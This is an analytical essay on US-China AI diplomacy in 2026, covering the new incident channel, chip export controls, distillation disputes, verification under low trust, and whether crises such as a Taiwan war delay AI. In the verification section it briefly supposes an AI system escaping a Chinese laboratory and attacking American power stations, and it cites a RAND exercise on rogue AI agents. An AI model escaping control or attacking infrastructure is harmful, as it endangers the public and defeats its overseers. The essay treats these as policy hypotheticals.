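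It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. On November 24, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as due that month. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but notes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

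### What produced the agreement

A security incident in the summer of 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. The channel came a few months later, but the timing alone does not show that the incident led to it, and neither government mentioned the incident in the sentences announcing the channel. Some journalists covered the two subjects together. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the words "AI-related incidents" link to a story about further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI at OpenAI, but that link is not evidence of what the negotiators had in mind.

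The diplomacy had also started earlier. Trump visited Beijing in May, and specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were already discussing the "uncertain promise" of new channels for consultation. Asia Times (2026) dates the first report of a planned AI dialogue to July 21. The incident may have turned a general plan for talks into a specific plan for alerts. Drafts from before the summer could show whether it did, if either government released them.

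Public alarm is a second possible cause. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. The heads of several American AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Alarm could explain why the leaders wanted to announce something about safety, though it came too late to explain why they had planned to talk.

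Trade diplomacy may have mattered at least as much. Bessent, whose main job is economic policy, led the American side, and officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two presidents were meeting unusually often, with a fourth meeting of the year planned for Miami, and officials needed results from each one. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that in October officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible "deliverable" for Shenzhen. Negotiators who needed something to announce by a certain date might well create a channel without defining an incident. But governments that are sincerely afraid also sometimes announce a plan first and work out the details later.

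The agreement between China and the US to set up an AI safety channel is weak evidence that crises produce cooperation. Their trade war was at its worst in 2025, and it produced no AI agreement. They agreed to the channel in a year when they were repairing relations. At the same summit, they extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both sides may have learned the value of stability from the trade war, since China had cut supplies of rare earth metals that American factories need. Even so, they reached the AI deal once tension between them was falling, and the Iran war did not prevent it.

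### Sources of mistrust

The leaders' warm words did not change American chip policy. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that they were ordering few while China tried to build its own. On the day Abiri's column appeared, Caixin also reported that Washington was blacklisting several companies in Southeast Asia, including one linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

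The second dispute is about copying. On September 8, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

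People dispute how much distillation has helped China. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

Like theft, distillation shortens any lead that a country hoped to use for safety work. American companies could respond by revealing less about how their models reason, but that would hinder outside safety researchers too.

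Both governments also describe their own progress as defensive. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls, and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If each side takes the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness, the security dilemma applies to talks as well as weapons.

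### China's position

China's official position is more favourable to international rules than the American one. Asked about the new dialogue, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking directly to the United States (Wu and Feng (2026), in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). A reporter at the same briefing suggested that the dialogue reflected the narrower American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel (Sputnik (2026), in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*).

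*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run outlet China Economic Net, welcomes the dialogue as a way to reduce misjudgement and prevent malicious use of AI. It also argues that technology and trade barriers only raise the cost of innovation. On this view, chip controls on China are an obstacle to safety cooperation, though American officials would answer that they are a safety measure.

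Supporting the United Nations also suits China's interests, because China would have more allies in a large forum than in a small one led by Washington. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, and it has founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September deal by warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both countries could accept a channel between their two governments because neither had to join the other's preferred forum.

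### Summits and safety institutes

The United States has also disagreed with its allies about AI rules. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a later summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

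The United States and Britain are the closest of allies, but they refused the document for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Their refusals do not fit a split between Western and Chinese blocs.

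More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, an apparent recovery from the Paris summit. But the declaration relied on voluntary measures and much of it was about spreading the benefits of AI, and Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatures is a poor measure of cooperation because governments can get more of them by asking for less.

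The network of AI safety institutes has lasted better. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members test models together, for example by running the same tests in several languages and comparing the results. This helps because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up a test slightly differently.

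In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its work can continue through a political quarrel because the members only have to agree on how to measure a danger, and each government decides what to do about it. The same arrangement means the network can't stop a model's release. China is not a member, though the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed would include much of the same work.

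### Europe's wish for independence

European governments have begun to treat dependence on American technology as a danger. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many AI chips 17 of the EU's 27 members could import. The Trump administration cancelled it that May. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs for opposing his wish to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat, but Europeans had seen that an ally might use its economic power against them.

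On November 13, 2026, EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven very large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness) reported that the EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030.

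Europe's AI gigafactories could raise or lower AI risk. If Europe used them to build its own leading models, it would add a competitor to the race, which increases the danger in most race models. Britain hurried its nuclear work at Windscale after the United States shut it out, and a shut-out Europe might hurry too. But European regulators could also use the computers to test models themselves, and Brussels would find it easier to enforce its law against an American company if European hospitals and banks had an alternative supplier. At €30 billion, the gigafactories seem more likely to help with testing and ordinary use than to put Europe in the lead, since the largest American companies spend several times as much in a year.

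### Joint chip controls

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines from several Japanese companies and from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing equipment. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips use. So when the United States restricted exports to China in October 2022, it needed other governments to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions on chip-making machines in 2023.

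Export controls that depend on several countries can fail if any one of them doesn't take part. If the Netherlands and the United States block sales of a type of machine to China but Japan allows them, China can still get the machine, and the other two have given up sales for nothing. Washington can sometimes block the sale anyway, because it claims the right to restrict foreign products made with American technology. But using that power against a friendly government makes that government more eager to do without American technology.

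The cost to allies is large. More than a third of ASML's 2024 sales were in China. China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China, several carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Allies who accept such losses will also notice that Trump has been willing since December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

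A serious break between the United States and its allies could therefore weaken the controls and so speed up AI development in China, but it might also remove one of Beijing's main grievances. These effects oppose each other, and nobody has measured either.

### Verification when trust is low

The less a government trusts its rival, the stronger the evidence of compliance it needs before it can accept a promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will limit its own AI training only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival is keeping the same limit, and that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country 5% of the time. If the government was 50% sure before the inspection, a clean report is enough as long as inspectors would catch at least 37% of cheats. If it was 30% sure, they would have to catch at least 73%.

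When trust falls from 50% to 30%, inspections have to be about twice as good. Distrustful governments are also the least willing to admit inspectors, who might be spies. Fragmentation therefore makes verification more necessary and harder to arrange. This probably explains the lack of any US-China limit on AI training better than a shortage of meetings does.

An incident channel needs less verification because the sender often wants to be believed. If an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and attacks American power stations, the Chinese government has good reason to say quickly that it did not order the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to deny it.

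Suppose American officials think an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. They expect a message saying it was an accident after 90% of accidents, and a false message saying the same after 60% of deliberate attacks. The message then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If it includes technical details they can check themselves, such as a copy of the escaped program and a list of infected servers, and a deliberate attacker would supply these only 10% of the time, their estimate rises to 90%. If the two countries were close to war and the officials initially put the chance of an accident at only 20%, the message alone would raise it to 27%, and the message with details would raise it to 69%.

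The two governments could prepare for this without laboratory inspections. Their technical staff could agree in advance what a warning should contain and practise sending one. Players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents needed China's help within days, so a tested contact in Beijing would have saved time even if they had doubted the first message. But a channel won't help if a government decides to stay silent, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl. A government might hide an AI accident to protect a company's reputation, or because the model was part of a secret military project.

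### How far fragmentation has blocked agreement

The arrangements differ greatly in what they ask of governments.

| Arrangement | Are both the US and China in it? | What governments give up | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | No, the US refused | Almost nothing | Hardly applies |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Almost nothing | Hardly applies |
| Testing network | No, China is outside | Staff time | Repeat one another's tests |
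| Incident channel | Yes | Some secrecy about accidents | Compare warnings with what they detect themselves |
| Pledge on military decisions | Yes | Major operations launched by AI alone | Almost no way |
| Chip controls | No, they are aimed at China | Billions of dollars in sales | Trade records and company accounts |

Rivals have managed narrow deals during a trade dispute and a war, so fragmentation does not prevent all cooperation. But neither US-China deal limits what a company may build, and Reuters quotes Bessent as saying that the military pledge has nothing to do with competition. The only arrangement that costs governments much money is one that allies made against a rival, and it is one of that rival's main complaints.

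The United States has rejected global AI rules in general and imposed few on its own companies, partly because of rivalry with China but also because of corporate lobbying and a dislike of regulation. If distrust of China were the only obstacle to stricter rules, the United States could have agreed on binding safety rules with Europe, Japan and Canada.

Fragmentation may do more harm to existing agreements. The incident channel depends on officials in each capital being willing to answer a call and believe what they hear. Officials hid information about Covid-19 despite the duty to report outbreaks. The reliability of the AI channel will likewise be unclear until one of the two countries has an embarrassing incident to report.

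## Whether crises delay advanced AI, and whether delay helps

A crisis could make the AI transition safer if it slowed AI development and people used the extra time well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on loss of control over AI, considered a mild form of this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He asked whether people would be more likely to build friendly AI ("FAI", or AI that shares human values) before unfriendly AI if the economy grew by 1% a year instead of 4%.

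His tentative answer was yes. He expected safety research to depend on a chain of insights, each building on the last, whereas developers of unfriendly AI could combine many separate pieces of work and rely more on computing power. A richer world can hire more researchers and buy more computers, which speeds up work that can be divided among many people but does much less for work that must be done in sequence.

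Suppose, with invented numbers, that building powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. Making it safe takes eight discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. With 100 researchers, powerful AI arrives after ten years, two years after the last safety discovery. If faster growth funds 200 researchers, it arrives after five years, three years before the last safety discovery.

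The researcher Wei Dai gave a simpler reason in a discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so extra time helps safety more.

One reader who objected to Yudkowsky's essay thought the argument needed so many assumptions that the chance of all being true was below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing many conditions for it and ignoring the other ways it could happen. Another objector expected a slowdown to make people more willing to take technological risks to restore growth, and less willing to cooperate or fund cautious dissenters. A third wanted people to develop AGI where trust was high and resources were plentiful, and feared that slow growth would make society "bitter and cutthroat".

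None of them offered data, but the objection about cooperation is stronger for a war than for a slow economy, because a war brings fear and secrecy along with delay. An economy can grow at 1% a year in peace, with governments on good terms.

Yudkowsky's picture of safety research is also out of date. Much of the work now consists of experiments on existing AI systems, rather than the something close to mathematics that he imagined. Many people can run these experiments at once, but they need computing power, so a chip shortage would slow them too.

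### State risks and step risks

Waiting can also be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and depends mostly on how people make the change. Loss of control during the AI transition is mainly a step risk, while nuclear war between hostile countries is a state risk.

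If advanced AI would protect people from other catastrophes, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Suppose a delay lowers the step risk from 10% to 8%, while other dangers add 0.2% a year. The 2 points gained are gone after about ten years. The break-even point depends heavily on the yearly figure:

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Years until waiting cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.07%, the average implied by Ord's estimates | About 29 |
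| 0.2% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 4 |
| 1% | 2 |

The first row subtracts Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI from his one in six for all existential risks, which leaves about 7% for non-AI risks over the century. At that rate, even a long delay would be worthwhile if it made the transition noticeably safer. But a war that delays AI also raises the yearly risk, perhaps to the figures in the lower rows, and could make the transition more dangerous by encouraging corner-cutting.

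The calculation overstates the danger of delay in one respect. A risk counts against waiting only if advanced AI would reduce it. If nuclear war would be just as likely after the transition, people would face that risk either way.

### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the crisis most likely to delay AI for years, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips there. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that the bottleneck was his company's output, not electricity (quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, 2026). Even an AI developer with plenty of money and electricity would therefore struggle to replace the lost chips.

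Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world $2.7 trillion and a full-scale conflict $10 trillion. According to estimates published by Insurance Journal (2026), a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would shrink the American economy by 6.6% in the first year and the Chinese economy by 11%. The economy of South Korea, the main source of memory for AI chips, would shrink by 23%.

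Estimates of the delay to chip production differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Even the shorter interruption would matter because computing power is growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth for all chips in use at 2.6 times a year. At Li's rate, the total would be almost five times as large after 20 months. If no new chips arrived in that time, the world would have about a fifth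 of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

The real loss would be smaller, because TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, and Intel and several Chinese companies make chips too. Developers would also still have their existing chips and could keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. But Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, largely because newer chips run them much more efficiently. Losing the newest chips would therefore slow the use of agents more than one would expect from the total.

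It is less clear which country would lose more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, because China is building its own chip industry. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI research that finds China more exposed than the United States to chip supply chain disruptions. The research covers disruptions in general, so the claims do not directly contradict each other.

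The United States would begin a war with far more chips than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States would also stop selling chips to China. It would probably keep its lead for a year or two, after which the balance would depend on how fast each country built factories. China might also bargain for better access to chip technology in talks to end a blockade or a war.

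*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which China takes Taiwan, the American AI boom collapses and China leads in AI by 2030 or earlier. That would delay American AI but would not necessarily give anyone more time to work on safety. If China caught up with the United States, the two would be in a close race, which is the most dangerous situation in most race models.

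AI progress could lead to such a conflict if, as Lawfare suggests, Beijing looked for ways to slow an American breakthrough. But a war could just as easily start over Taiwan's status, before either government took AGI seriously. The safety benefit would probably be larger in that case, because neither army would have a particular reason to put its remaining chips into a race for AGI.

### The effects of the Iran war

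The war with Iran has tested a milder version of this argument. Six weeks after the war began, Epoch AI predicted in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of AI computing.

The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas. But TSMC's electricity cost only about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so it could easily pay double. Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten chip production. American data centres, the largest group in the world, were protected because the United States produces more gas than it uses.

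Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable. Epoch AI estimated that a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could be enough to stop some projects. In the Gulf, Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres and threatened to destroy a giant one being built for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have held more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. It was more concerned about Gulf investment in AI, which amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, though total spending on AI equipment and buildings may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

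The helium shortage has lasted longer. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and before the war Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. In July the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that helium prices had at least doubled since March and that chipmakers were using up their stocks. The shortage continued in October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Epoch AI had expected AI chipmakers to outbid other buyers, which would leave less helium for uses such as hospital scanners.

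So far the forecast looks right. Sales of AI computing power were still growing at about 2.5 times a year in the middle of 2026, and Broadcom had doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips in one quarter. But the war was only four months old then, and chips take months to make, so factories may have started many of these chips before the shortages hit.

### Debt and the AI boom

The war may affect AI more through interest rates than through gas or helium. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the war has raised energy prices and contributed to higher interest rates worldwide.

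AI companies depend more on borrowing than they used to. In April, Epoch AI expected the largest technology companies' cash flows to pay for much of the growth in computing. By June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that spending on equipment and buildings at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies.

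Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop these companies. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion costs about $3 billion a year, which is little compared with what they spend. A refusal to lend would be much more serious. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. But the Bank did not predict a crash, and it said AI investment was still supporting economic growth.

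Even a crash might not delay AI for long. Creditors would sell bankrupt companies' data centres cheaply, and the buyers could start using them again. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, later internet companies used fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. A short slump might likewise mostly change who owned the computers, but a slump of several years would cause a substantial delay because AI chips lose their value much faster than cables.

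### How war can speed up technology

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for one of the largest programmes of applied research in American history. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention it funded and found that the money helped to create clusters of technology companies across the country. High-tech employment and the number of new high-tech businesses also rose. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because researchers and companies benefited from being near one another and new work built on old.

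This is strong evidence that a war can speed up research in the places and fields a government chooses, but weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because wartime money may have drawn scientists away from other work. In 1942, for example, the US government stopped companies from making television sets for the public, while radar research advanced some of the electronics that television later used.

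AI could follow a similar pattern, with commercial work slowing while military work speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war cuts the yearly supply of AI chips from 100 to 40, and that the government raises the military's share from 5% to 20%. Commercial developers' supply would fall from 95 to 32, but the military's would rise from 5 to 8. Anyone who looked only at total chip sales would think AI had slowed down, even though military projects, the most secret ones, had sped up.

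One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested in 2013 that a cold war between the United States and China would slow economic growth but speed up research with both civilian and military uses. The reader assumed that governments spent far more on research than companies did. Companies now spend more than governments on AI research, so a government that wanted AI quickly would probably take over or direct commercial projects. A large company could then lose most of its customers in a war and still build more powerful AI, with fewer outsiders able to examine it.

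### Unplanned and chosen delays

An unplanned delay may do little for safety research, because the crisis that causes it can also take away the field's money and staff. Suppose powerful AI is five years away and 1,000 people work on safety, which gives them 5,000 researcher-years. If a crisis adds two years but cuts their number to 700, they have only 4,900. If Yudkowsky is right that some discoveries must come one after another, the two extra years would still help with those.

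Safety research might suffer more than other AI research. A company short of chips has a reason to reserve them for products that make money, and one of Yudkowsky's readers wondered whether nonprofit organisations do especially badly in recessions. Governments could protect safety research by funding it, but a government at war may prefer to spend the money on weapons.

Progress may also speed up after a delay. If chip supplies stopped for 20 months, developers could spend that time finding better methods. When supplies returned, they would apply those methods to a sudden increase in computing power, and AI might improve faster than it would have without the interruption. The shortage would give testers extra time but little new to test, and they would have less time when they needed it most, after supplies returned.

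A deliberate delay can come at a more useful moment than one caused by a crisis. Developers could pause after a test revealed a warning sign, keep their safety staff and computers, and continue once they understood the problem. The two or three months' wait that Amodei proposed might therefore help more than a year-long chip shortage that came too early.

However, a chip shortage has an advantage over an agreed pause, because it does not depend on trust. Rival governments would have to verify that each was keeping to a pause, but a developer without chips has to slow down. This advantage holds only if the shortage affects everyone. If one country has stockpiled chips or its own factories, it can continue while its rival waits, and the rival has a reason to hurry as soon as it can buy chips again.
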